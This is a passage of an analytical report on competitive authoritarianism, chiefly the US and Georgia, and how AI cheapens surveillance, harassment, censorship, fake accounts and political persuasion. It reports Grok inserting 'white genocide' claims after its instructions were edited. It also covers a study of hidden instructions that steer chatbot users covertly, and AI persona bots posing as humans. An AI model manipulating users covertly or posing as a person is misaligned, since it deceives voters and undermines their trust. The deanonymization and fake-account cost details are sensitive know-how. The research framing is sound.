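In February 2026 V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, said that the United States had already become an electoral autocracy, Michigan Public reported. Levitsky agreed that the country had become authoritarian but called its system "a mild form of competitive authoritarianism".

In a fuller assessment that October, *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, Levitsky and Way applied eleven criteria from their earlier research (the 2006 draft lists nine). They found American authoritarianism comparable to Hungary's under Orbán and far milder than that of Russia or Serbia in the 1990s. They based this mainly on the administration's use of federal law enforcement and other agencies against news organisations, lawyers, universities and individual critics. They also cited partisan redistricting and money that the administration coerced from corporations.

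Levitsky and colleagues had described many of these abuses in January, and most of them match items in the scoring rules:

- **Harassing critics.** The administration investigated, or threatened to investigate, dozens of people whom Trump considers enemies. They include Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, whom it accused of mortgage fraud. It also dropped a case against an ally, Tom Homan, whom undercover FBI agents had recorded accepting $50,000 in cash.
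- **Harassing the media.** Trump sued *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*, and the federal broadcasting regulator opened investigations into ABC, CBS, NPR and other outlets.
- **Punishing the opposition's funders.** Trump ordered the Justice Department to investigate ActBlue, a platform through which Democrats raise money. Reid Hoffman, one of the party's largest donors, has cut his contributions and says he fears retribution.

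Presidents before Trump also had opponents investigated, but Levitsky and colleagues argue that no administration since 1974 has done anything remotely similar to what his has done. The Justice Department prosecuted politicians from both parties under George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Joe Biden, and it prosecuted Biden's son while Biden was president.

The classification also depends on whether the abuse handicaps the opposition. For example, in Trump's first term, large top-tier firms represented the plaintiffs in roughly 75 percent of lawsuits against his executive orders. In 2025, after the administration had threatened the clients of firms with Democratic ties, the share fell to 15 percent. Opponents could still sue, but they often had to rely on smaller firms with fewer staff and less money.

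Levitsky and Way do not expect the regime to consolidate, because American companies, civic groups and private citizens have so much wealth and independence that government abuse does less damage than it would elsewhere. In an article dated a month before the November 2026 midterms, they considered an opposition victory likely. Even if the opposition won, they argue, democracy would remain fragile until both major parties committed to defending it.

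### Objections to the verdict

Kurt Weyland, a political scientist who studies populism, applies a stricter standard for calling a regime competitive authoritarian. In Michigan Public's *Hundreds of scholars say U.S. is swiftly heading toward authoritarianism* (2025), he argues that populist leaders elsewhere moved their countries toward it by writing new constitutions that concentrated power. In the United States, he says, "that is out of the question". Trump also lacked the popularity that helped such leaders. Nayib Bukele of El Salvador had approval ratings above 90 percent and won re-election in a landslide, whereas Trump's approval was 43 percent in a poll at the time.

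Weyland was speaking in April 2025, before many of the events that Levitsky and colleagues cite. But none of those events changed the constitution, so they do not refute his point. Levitsky and Way used similar reasoning when they argued that Poland survived as a democracy partly because its ruling party never won the majority it needed to rewrite the constitution. But their scoring rules contain no item on constitutional change. They classify a regime by how its government treats opponents now, and consider separately whether the regime will last. They and Weyland are fairly close on the second question.

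Other scholars point to how freely Americans still criticise the president. NPR's *Is the U.S. slipping into 'Competitive Authoritarianism?'* (2026) reports two of their examples. The television host Jimmy Kimmel stayed on the air although Trump repeatedly called for him to be fired, and citizens routinely protest in the streets and attack the president's policies online. These examples are good evidence against full authoritarianism but weaker evidence against competitive authoritarianism, where, by Levitsky and Way's definition, people can usually meet, publish and protest. They still help in judging how severe the abuse is, because it is hard to call an opposition seriously handicapped if it carries on undeterred.

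Levitsky and colleagues would reply that deterrence has to be judged by the people who fall silent. The public can see when a network cancels a programme, but cannot know how many editors softened a headline or how many reporters dropped a story out of fear. This is probably the hardest part of the disagreement to settle, because articles never published and donations never made leave little evidence.

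Surveys of experts are a partial substitute. The research group Bright Line Watch regularly asks American political scientists to rate their country's democracy from 0 to 100. According to The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score*, about 600 of them gave it an average of 57 in 2026, down from 67 in December 2024. Ratings had largely stabilised, but at a lower level than in any period since the series began in 2017.

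A fall of ten points is large, but it does not settle the classification, because the scale has no threshold below which a country stops being a democracy. The experts are academics, and the administration has investigated dozens of universities and frozen billions of dollars in research funding. They may therefore know more about its methods than most people do, but they may also judge it more harshly.

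### Can expert ratings be trusted?

The same doubt applies to global claims. V-Dem's 2026 report, which the Shanker Institute (2026) quotes, concludes that "Democracy is back to 1978 levels for the average global citizen". This average is weighted by population, so a decline in India affects it far more than one in Lesotho. It also depends heavily on country experts' ratings.

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged such findings in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at indicators that require little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Either experts had become more pessimistic, or incumbents had moved to methods that these indicators miss. Little and Meng could not rule out hidden decline, but they argued that the existing evidence did not establish it.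 Carl Henrik Knutsen and other scholars associated with V-Dem defended expert coding, replying that simple counts cover only part of what democracy means and that choosing and coding them also takes judgement.

Turnover rates can miss manipulation. Suppose incumbents would lose 40 of 100 elections if all were fair, but they tilt 50 of them and thereby avoid five defeats. Turnover falls from 40 to 35 percent. In a sample of 100 elections, a rate of 40 percent has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the fall could easily be chance. In the other 45 tilted elections, the incumbent either would have won anyway or lost despite the advantage, so the tilting does not affect the turnover rate. Orbán's defeat in April 2026 counts as a healthy turnover even though Levitsky and Way had classified his regime as authoritarian.

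Expert ratings can also err in the opposite direction, by showing backsliding that never happened. Suppose a country is as democratic as it was ten years ago, but its raters have spent those years reading about democratic decline and now interpret every new election law as part of it. They might lower the country's score from 65 to 60.

Standards also shift with a country's surroundings. Larry Diamond, a scholar of democracy, recalls in *Thinking About Hybrid Regimes* that observers in the 1970s and 1980s debated whether Mexico, Senegal and Singapore were democracies, as their governments insisted. The debates faded when neighbouring countries democratised and the contrast became obvious. The later judgement was probably better, but it changed partly because of the comparison, not because the three governments had done anything new.

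Evidence about particular countries can help to distinguish the two errors. If experts have become more pessimistic in general, ratings should fall even where governments have done nothing unusual, but real manipulation should coincide with new laws, lawsuits and dismissals that other people can verify. Levitsky and Way's method helps here because each mark refers to a kind of act, so a critic can ask which act justified it. Scholars still have to use judgement, but they can more easily see where they disagree.

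### What AI would do to the scores

Levitsky and Way wrote their criteria for unfair competition when harassment and propaganda needed many people. Some of the criteria would still identify the same abuse if software carried it out, but others depend on traces that automated abuse might not leave.

| Possible AI-run tactic | Closest scored item | Would a scorer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent drafts and files hundreds of libel suits against newspapers | Harassing the media | Yes, because every suit has a defendant and a court record |
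| A classifier selects opposition donors for tax audits | Harassing critics, or unequal resources | In part, because the audits are visible but the reason for choosing each target is not |
| A classifier searches social media posts to identify critics | Surveillance, under harassing critics | Only if a leak, a lawsuit or official records expose it |
| A language model runs thousands of fake accounts that praise the incumbent | No close match | Probably not, because the media items concern ownership, bribery, bias in outlets and censorship |
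| A ministry uses a language model to produce the ruling party's campaign material | Unequal resources | Less easily than before, because fewer employees take part |

The use of public employees is the clearest case of an item that could become misleading. *Competitive Authoritarianism* notes that governments in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine mobilised teachers, doctors and junior officials for election campaigns. Thousands of people therefore knew about the abuse. If a small office with a language model did part of this work, a scorer could find fewer mobilised employees and record an improvement, even though the ruling party was still campaigning at public expense.

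Scorers would need to look for patterns in tax audits, since each audit may be lawful on its own. If the tax office audited 6 percent of the opposition's donors and 2 percent of the ruling party's, and the two groups had similar incomes and tax affairs, the difference would be evidence of selective enforcement. Detecting that difference requires a list of the people the office audited, which a government is unlikely to publish.

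The broadest item, the systematic use of state institutions against the opposition, could cover any of these tactics, but to apply it a scorer has to show that the tactic seriously reduced the opposition's ability to compete. That is difficult with fake accounts, because their existence does not prove that they changed anyone's vote.

AI could also make experts' ratings more biased. Once experts know that a government can monitor critics or run fake accounts cheaply, some may assume that it does and lower their ratings without evidence. Others may give the government the benefit of the doubt and miss real abuse. Both groups could check their assumptions against records of which people a system flagged, who ordered the search and what officials did with the results, but the incumbent usually controls those records.

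## Does AI make it cheaper to harass opponents?

AI has already made some of the work of harassing opponents much cheaper. Police can identify people in a crowd with facial recognition, and language models can read what critics write and help identify them. There is less evidence that AI has cut the cost of building a legal case against an opponent, and most punishments still need police officers and judges.

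The table divides harassment into five steps and separates what governments have deployed from what researchers have tested or critics fear.

| Step | Labour it used to need | What AI can now do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target | Informers, and officers who know local activists by sight | Match faces to identity photographs, or link anonymous accounts to names | Face matching deployed; account matching tested |
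| Watch the target | Teams to follow people and read what they write | Follow a face across cameras, or summarise thousands of posts | Deployed |
| Build a pretext | Investigators and lawyers to search accounts, articles and forms | Search the same records and draft the complaint | Face-matched video deployed; searches of tax and similar records mostly feared |
| Act | Police, tax inspectors, judges, and people to write abuse | Generate notices, threats and fake sexual images | Partly deployed |
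| Deter others | Visible policing and well-publicised punishments | Make it likelier that each participant pays later | Deployed, with mixed results |

### Facial recognition in Georgia

Georgia, which the Georgian Dream party has governed since 2012, is an example of how the steps work together. Daily protests began in late 2024, after a disputed parliamentary election and the government's decision to suspend its bid to join the European Union. A report from the OSCE's human rights office, ODIHR (2026), found "marked democratic backsliding" and a pattern of violence and other abuses against protesters.

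The police first used older methods such as water cannon and rubber bullets, and they detained at least 486 people in November and December 2024, according to *Seen and Silenced*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems. The crowds kept returning. Then people started receiving fines for things they had done weeks or months before.

One fine went to a lecturer in her 40s, whom AlgorithmWatch calls Nino. In March 2025 a court summoned her for blocking a road two and a half months earlier, and at the hearing she saw footage of herself at the protest. The fine was 5,000 lari, or about €1,620. She never received the ticket, and five months later the authorities froze her bank accounts. She raised the money from supporters and largely stopped protesting.

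Georgia's interior ministry has bought a facial recognition system called Polyface from Papillon, a Moscow company, since 2013. Programs of this kind convert a face into a list of numbers and look for the closest match among lists made from photographs of known people, in this case from the civil registry. AlgorithmWatch compared camera footage with the ministry's contracts and the product's documentation, and identified three ways to use it:

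- **Automatic scanning.** The camera moves across a crowd and pauses on each face long enough to capture a usable image.
- **Directed search.** An officer points a camera at one person, zooms in and checks the face against the database. A 2024 contract removed a limit of 30 officers doing this at once.
- **Watchlists.** Officials load photographs of activists or previously fined protesters, and the system alerts them when a camera spots one.

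Court evidence points to the second use. In a January 2025 video that the ministry submitted as evidence, a camera follows a single protester along the street, according to the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association (GYLA), cited in InterPressNews' *GYLA*. It is unclear how many of the fines began with a software match. Human Rights Watch says that convictions frequently rest on surveillance video, but describes the use of facial recognition as "reported". One lawyer learned of it only because a prosecutor let slip in court that "we use Artificial Intelligence".

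The equipment was cheap for a state. The Democracy Research Institute's *Biometric Surveillance and Tracking in Georgia* (2026) counts 9,822 cameras in the ministry's network, of which 2,589 read licence plates. From December 2024 the ministry and the city of Tbilisi bought cameras and licences worth about $1.2 million, including 251 cameras with built-in facial recognition.

Fines on protesters may have covered much of this cost. GYLA counted at least 2 million lari (around €640,000) in fines by March 2025, which is more than half the price of the new equipment. The News International's *Georgia cracks down on pro-EU protests with crippling fines* cites an opposition party's far higher figure of over $6.5 million in a single month, in a country where average pay is about $740 a month. The two counts are too far apart to give a reliable total, and protesters may not have paid every fine.

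### Other governments at protests

Indian police have used facial recognition similarly. *Explained* (Kava and Karunakaran) describes the Delhi police's use of it, and of smart glasses at protests. A case before the Delhi High Court challenges the surveillance of one such protest, and India has no law specifically on facial recognition. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) reports that the government has used surveillance technology and AI against waves of student protests. *The global net* (Anna, 2026) summarises a Tech Policy Press report that police have also identified and arrested people on their way to a protest. Stopping people beforehand may hurt an opposition more than fining them later, because it makes the rally smaller.

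In the United States, the concern is partly about what existing systems could do. Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, warns that a network of cameras sold to read licence plates can also track dissenters, but this is not a documented case like Georgia's.

### Reading posts and finding donors

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people who write online under false names. A language model first summarised a user's posts into a profile of their career, interests and likely location or background. The agent then searched the web for a real person who matched. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a government could investigate 10,000 accounts for $10,000 to $40,000. To be able to check the answers, the researchers used accounts whose owners were already public and removed the identifying details.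 People who have deliberately hidden their identity may leave fewer clues.

Security agencies can use AI to sift messages, posts, bank records and location data much faster than people can. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, argue that falling prices are spreading such methods to governments that could not afford them before. They report that the average score on an index of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They name AI as a big factor in the rise, but the index also covers internet shutdowns and censorship, which governments can carry out without AI.

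Governments can use immigration law to punish critics who are not citizens. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was starting AI-assisted reviews of foreign students' social media accounts, to find and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. But at a trial that July, a homeland security official testified that most of the names his analysts examined had come from Canary Mission, a website that compiles profiles of pro-Palestinian activists by hand.

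An official who wanted to punish an opponent's donors could often identify them without AI. American campaigns, for example, have to disclose the names of their larger donors. AI would be more useful for matching those names to tax returns, government contracts and business licences. This is still mainly a fear, although it would not be technically difficult.

### Building a pretext

As Levitsky and colleagues observed, investigators who look long enough can find an infraction in almost anyone's records. The main expense is the search. Suppose a tax office wants to examine 2,000 opposition donors and each file takes an investigator 40 hours. The job would take 80,000 hours, or a year's work for about 44 people. If an AI agent read the files first and an investigator spent one hour checking each of them, the job would take 2,000 hours of investigators' time, or slightly more than a year's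 work for one person.

Cheaper harassment would matter most for minor opponents. Putin's government could always find enough investigators for an oil magnate such as Khodorkovsky, but it would not have spent a week investigating a teacher who gave $50 to a party. Similarly, if an AI agent drafted the complaints, suing even a small newspaper for libel would be cheap, and its editor would have to pay a lawyer to answer each one. The newspaper could use a language model to draft its replies, but it would still face the hearings.

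Some of the conditions for using AI to harass opponents exist. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, from American licence-plate readers to a Chinese police platform. They found cases where governments used administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, and where human oversight was meaningless because staff didn't follow the rules. These problems appeared in both democracies and autocracies. Sania and colleagues chose the systems partly because public documents about them existed, so the study cannot show how common such abuse is.

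In Georgia, changes in the law probably did more than software to make it easier to find pretexts for harassing opponents. The ruling party raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari, banned face coverings at protests and required people to notify the authorities before gathering, even on a pavement. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2025) calls the effect a criminalisation of peaceful protest. A few seconds of video were now enough evidence, so prosecutors no longer had to search anyone's accounts.

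In January 2026, for example, a Tbilisi court jailed Sandro Megrelishvili for four days for allegedly obstructing pedestrians on a pavement five weeks earlier and ignoring police instructions to leave, according to Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026). Laws like these also work against people the government knows well. *Tbilisi Protesters Persist Amid Arrests and Fines* describes how Vakho Sanaia, a television news anchor, missed his evening broadcast in October 2025 because a court had jailed him for six days for allegedly blocking a road.

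### Online abuse and sexual deepfakes

A government or its supporters can abuse opponents online without a legal pretext. They once had to pay people to write the threats and insults, and targets could often recognise the repeated wording. A language model can now write thousands of different messages, each mentioning the target's family, street or latest article.

Sexual deepfakes are fake images or videos that put a real person's face in a sexual scene. They used to require skilled editing, but an image-generation program can now make one from a few ordinary photographs. Politicians and journalists are easy targets because many pictures of them are public, and most victims are women. In an early case in 2018, a fake pornographic video of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist and critic of the government, spread online. She later wrote that she had become more cautious about what she posted.

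It is still unclear who made that video, and this uncertainty helps an incumbent. Supporters can produce the abuse without orders, so the government only has to avoid investigating it. Opponents can make deepfakes of ministers just as cheaply, but the incumbent has the advantage of controlling the police, who can investigate those deepfakes and ignore abuse of opponents.

### The calibration dilemma

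AI is much less reliable at predicting which unknown people will become a threat. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that this limits how much control any ruler can get from AI. If officials set a low threshold for flagging people, they punish the innocent and provoke anger, but if they set a high one, they miss real opponents. The paper calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argues that better software can shift the trade-off but never remove it.

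Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country of 10 million people has 1,000 protest organisers and the police do not know who they are.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of organisers the classifier catches | 99% | 60% |
| Share of everyone else it wrongly flags | 1% | 0.01% |
| Organisers flagged | 990 | 600 |
| Organisers missed | 10 | 400 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
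| Organisers as a share of everyone flagged | about 1% | about 38% |

The loose setting sounds extremely accurate, yet about 99 of every 100 people it flags are innocent. The reason is that organisers are so rare. If *p* is their share of the population, *c* the share of them the classifier catches and *w* the share of everyone else it wrongly flags, then

**organisers as a share of everyone flagged = (*p* × *c*) ÷ (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*)**

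Here *p* is only 0.0001, so even a *w* of 1 percent produces a hundred times as many false alarms as real finds. The strict setting reduces false alarms to about 1,000 but leaves 400 organisers free to work.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons why the problem will last. Once people know what the system detects, they change their behaviour, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so a classifier trained on last year's dissidents gets worse at identifying this year's. Officials also distort the data. They may hide incidents when under pressure to show stability, or exaggerate them when under pressure to show vigilance.

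They argue that the result is "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people revolt and then suddenly loosens it. Their main example is China's pandemic health code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status and could confine those with red to their homes. People across the country protested against lockdowns and other controls in November 2022, and the government dropped many of the restrictions in December. This is suggestive, but the protests were against the whole lockdown policy, so they are weak evidence about the effects of one classifier's errors.

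### How far the dilemma reaches

The police can ease this dilemma with a second check. Suppose they send everyone flagged by the loose setting to an AI agent that reads each person's posts and contacts. If the agent keeps 90 percent of the organisers and 1 percent of the innocent people, the final list has 891 organisers and about 1,000 innocent people. The strict setting found only 600 organisers for the same number of mistakes. At $4 a person, the price in the deanonymisation experiment, reviewing about 101,000 people would cost roughly $400,000. The gain depends on the agent using different information from the classifier, because otherwise it would tend to repeat the classifier's mistakes.

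The dilemma also applies mainly to predictions about strangers. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect, and competitive authoritarian tactics mostly target people the state can already identify. Candidates register with an electoral commission, editors print their names in their newspapers, and donors often appear in public records. An incumbent who wants to harass 300 candidates can therefore find them without scanning 10 million people.

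In 2022, for example, officials in China's Henan province reportedly turned health codes red for depositors who had lost access to their savings and planned to travel to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the case as evidence of how such systems lose legitimacy. But the officials knew who the depositors were, so they were not trying to predict anything.

Georgia's fines are closer to this case too. The police had video of people standing in a road and wanted their names. Face matching also makes mistakes, but a wrong match is easier to catch than a wrong prediction because a court can compare the defendant with the footage.

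False alarms may matter less to a ruler who mainly wants people to be afraid. In the loose setting above, an organiser has a 99 percent chance of being flagged and anyone else has a 1 percent chance, so staying quiet is still much safer, even though nearly everyone on the list is innocent. The 100,000 innocent people and their families are still a problem for the ruler, especially one who has to win an election.

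People can fear surveillance technology more than its abilities warrant. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, a mathematical study from 2025, points out that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately after news of American internet surveillance broke in June 2013. Readers had learned about the surveillance, but the penalties for reading those articles had not changed. Anastasopoulos and Lian call a government's exaggeration of its abilities the "panopticon bluff", after an imagined prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes.

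### What happened to protest in China

The best statistical evidence on whether facial recognition reduces protest comes from China in the 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with police contracts for facial recognition. Police bought more of the technology after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which affects protests but does not depend on what the police have bought. They tested whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI than elsewhere.

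Protest-friendly weather increased unrest less where police had bought more AI. With an average amount of police AI, a one-unit rise in the measure of such weather increased unrest by 0.92 units. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69 units, or about a quarter less. When police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, nor did AI bought by other government departments. Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

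The standard error on the main estimate is large enough that the reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half. Police AI was also not randomly distributed, so places that bought a lot of it may have differed in other ways, although Beraja and colleagues ruled out several of these differences.

A later study supports the distinction between cameras and identification. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, mapped cameras in China using 8.2 million street-view images and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a little further away. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests overall, which the paper attributes to police stopping organisers before a protest could grow. The city-level finding is a correlation and may partly reflect other things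 those cities did.

The technology has also spread abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, identified 1,636 international surveillance AI deals. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. Their democratic institutions tended to weaken at the same time, but a government that is cracking down may buy surveillance AI and weaken institutions without one causing the other.

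### Why China is an imperfect guide

China is a closed regime, so its police can detain an organiser without worrying about an opposition newspaper, an independent judge or the next election. Under competitive authoritarianism, each of these can make harassment harder. The Delhi police, for instance, have to defend their cameras in court. Such checks can also disappear. Georgia's data protection authority did not act on GYLA's request to examine the use of facial recognition on protesters, and parliament abolished the authority from March 2026.

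The effect could also be larger than in China. Georgians had been free to protest without a permit, so many protesters had jobs, savings and families that they had not expected to put at risk. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) describes a similar split in Turkey, where students kept protesting while journalists, academics and public employees increasingly withdrew or censored themselves. An opposition party needs such people as candidates, advisers and donors, so losing them may hurt it more than the size of the crowds suggests.

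AlgorithmWatch's reporting only partly supports its conclusion that surveillance finally broke Georgia's protest movement. After 580 days, hundreds and perhaps thousands of people still gathered every evening. Several of those who had stopped blamed the cameras, but some also mentioned the new criminal penalties, and the government had seized the funds that used to pay protesters' fines. Interviews cannot show how much of the decline each of these caused.

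Çetinkaya and Lubrani judged in January 2026 that protest in Serbia was energetic but rarely led to lasting change, partly because the authorities had invested heavily in surveillance and put selective pressure on protesters. The student movement behind those protests later won at the polls. A government that uses facial recognition to identify people at a rally still cannot use it to see how they vote in a secret ballot.

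## Does AI help a government control the media and persuade voters?

AI makes it cheaper for a government to censor posts, produce propaganda and run fake accounts. In experiments, chatbots change people's political views more than human experts do. But participants in most of those experiments were paid to have a political conversation, and the effect was about a tenth as large when people used a chatbot for their own purposes. Controlling which messages reach voters probably helps an incumbent more than having the most persuasive chatbot.

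### Controlling the media without closing it

Competitive authoritarian governments can usually control a newspaper through a friendly owner, without shutting it down. A businessman who depends on public contracts buys the paper, makes its coverage less critical of the government and makes up any losses through the contracts. In Hungary, Fidesz's allies acquired much of the press.

State advertising puts pressure on outlets whose owners are not allies of the government. Governments have ordinary reasons to advertise, such as announcing a vaccination campaign, and in a small market the state may be the biggest advertiser. Suppose a newspaper gets 30 percent of its income from state advertising and has a 5 percent profit margin. If ministries move their advertising to a friendlier rival, the paper has to cut more than a quarter of its costs or close. Companies that want government contracts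 may also stop advertising in the paper.

Lawsuits wear down the outlets that stay critical, as in Croatia in the 1990s. Once owners have reasons to obey, the government can send daily instructions on how to cover each event, as President Kuchma's staff did with Ukrainian television stations.

All these methods rely on a government having only a few owners and editors to pressure. Peru's intelligence service could buy favourable television coverage with contracts, but it could not have signed a contract with every citizen who posts online. AI could help governments influence this much larger group.

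### Automated censorship

Censors have to find unwelcome posts before many people read them. Lists of banned words miss jokes, misspellings and sarcasm, and they block harmless posts that contain a banned word. A language model can classify posts by their meaning, and officials can change its instructions within minutes, for example to flag any post that blames the government for a flood.

One of the clearest known cases is a leaked dataset, apparently Chinese, that TechCrunch reported on in March 2025. It contained 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag sensitive content, including complaints about rural poverty and police extorting money from local businesspeople.

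AI could greatly reduce the number of censors a government needs. Suppose people in a country write 5 million political posts a day and a censor can read 2,000. Reading every post would take 2,500 censors. If a classifier passed only the most suspicious 1 percent to humans, 25 would be enough.

Mistakes also matter less when a classifier hides posts than when police use one to decide whom to arrest. A false alarm hides a harmless post, and its author may never find out why so few people saw it. Officials can therefore set a low threshold for hiding posts without provoking much anger.

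Getting platforms to cooperate is the harder part for most competitive authoritarian governments. Chinese companies run China's platforms and have to obey the censors. Elsewhere, people often post on American platforms, so the government has to demand removals and threaten fines or a ban if the company refuses. An AI agent could write thousands of these demands, but the company would still decide whether to comply. Large countries will get compliance more easily than small ones, because the company would lose more revenue by leaving.

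### Content that crowds out reporting

A government can also leave critical reports online but post so much other material that fewer people notice them. China did this with human labour long before language models. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that people working for the government posted about 448 million social media comments a year under false pretences. Most of the comments praised the country or changed the subject, and few argued with critics.

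A language model can do the same writing for a small fraction of the wages. It also lets a government ally own a news site in every town without employing reporters there, because it can rewrite ministry press releases as local stories. Such a site can survive with hardly any readers or advertisers, while the independent paper it competes with still has to pay journalists.

It is less clear how much real reporting this displaces. People choose what to read, and platforms rank posts partly by how readers react, so a million dull articles may reach almost nobody. Flooding probably works best when there is little competing information, for example when someone searches for a local scandal that only one newspaper has covered.

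### Fake accounts that answer back

Older fake accounts mostly repeated slogans. An AI agent can give an account a home town, a job and a history of ordinary posts, then reply to what a particular person has just written.

Altman (2026) writes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI persona bots operated on an unprecedented scale in India's 2024 general election. He also describes a fictional European referendum in 2029 in which artificial mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue in local dialects on thousands of forums. A Russian network is better documented. In July 2024 the US Justice Department said it had disrupted 968 accounts on X, many of them posing as Americans, whose operators had used AI to create the profiles. It said an editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT had organised the software's development. The network targeted foreigners, so it is only indirect evidence of what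 an incumbent might do at home.

Using AI to write replies on social media would be cheap. If 10,000 accounts each posted 20 replies of 100 words a day, they would produce 20 million words. This would cost $200 a day at an assumed price of $10 per million words written, which includes the cost of having the model read the posts it replies to. Without AI, the same work would take 1,000 people, each writing 200 replies a day. The accounts may cost more than the words, because platforms ask for phone numbers or proof of identity and delete the networks they detect.

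A chatbot's arguments may not be much more persuasive when it pretends to be human. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, even when they thought they were talking to a human expert. This was probably because the arguments themselves were persuasive. Posing as a human is useful mainly because it gets the account into conversations that people would not start with a government chatbot. It also makes the incumbent look more popular than he is.

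### Pressure on chatbots

Some voters now ask chatbots for information they might once have looked up in a newspaper. According to Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, surveys find that 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. A government that could influence the chatbots' answers could reach these voters without running its own social media accounts.

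The quickest way to change a chatbot's answers is to edit its system prompt, the instructions that the company gives the model before each conversation and that users normally do not see. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode as an example of how a company could steer millions of users. No government was known to be behind it, and users noticed quickly because the claims were out of place.

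Governments can put the same kind of pressure on companies by law. Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Companies have to train and test their models to comply, so the rule costs the state little. A competitive authoritarian government could ask more quietly, hinting at a tax investigation or a lost contract.

A chatbot's omissions would be harder to notice than false claims. It might decline to discuss a minister's corruption case, or recommend only state broadcasters as sources. The effect on votes could still be small. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the 2024 ballot measures, and gave the others a traditional digital guide. The chatbot improved people's answers to in-depth questions but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they voted. Removing political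 information from a chatbot might therefore leave voters less informed without moving many of them towards the incumbent.

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so governments can influence their answers indirectly. If the incumbent's allies own most of a region's news sites, the chatbot will find mostly favorable reports, and nobody has to contact the AI company. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instructions they tested.

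### How much can a chatbot persuade?

The largest experiments are in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* later published. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the difference in ratings between the groups measures the persuasive effect.

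Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people about real candidates in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Lin's team ran similar tests with about 1,500 people in Canada and about 2,100 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections (Scientific American, *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

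*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses.

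| Experiment | Immediate effect of talking to the AI | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| Political issues, Britain (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | About 9 to 12 points out of 100 for the leading models | 36 to 42 percent of one model's effect after a month |
| Candidates (Lin and colleagues, 2025) | 2 to 3 points out of 100 in the US, up to 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after a month |
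| AI against human experts (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points, against 7.3 for human persuaders | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months, against 0.4 for humans |
| Signing petitions (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.8 percentage points more people signed in one study and 19.7 in another | Signing was a single act |

The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote. The effect was probably smaller in the United States because most Americans already had firm views about Trump. Even there, it was larger than the average effect of political advertising, according to Vargiu and Nai.

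AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. It moved people 4.6 points more than the elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. It also raised more money for charity than canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the same cause. Neither effect on donations was detectable about four and a half months later.

The petition study found that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support a petition, but got signatures mostly from those who did. This suggests that a political party's chatbots might be better at getting supporters to act than at converting opponents. But signing an online petition takes much less effort than voting, so the effect on turnout could be far smaller.

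### What makes a chatbot persuasive

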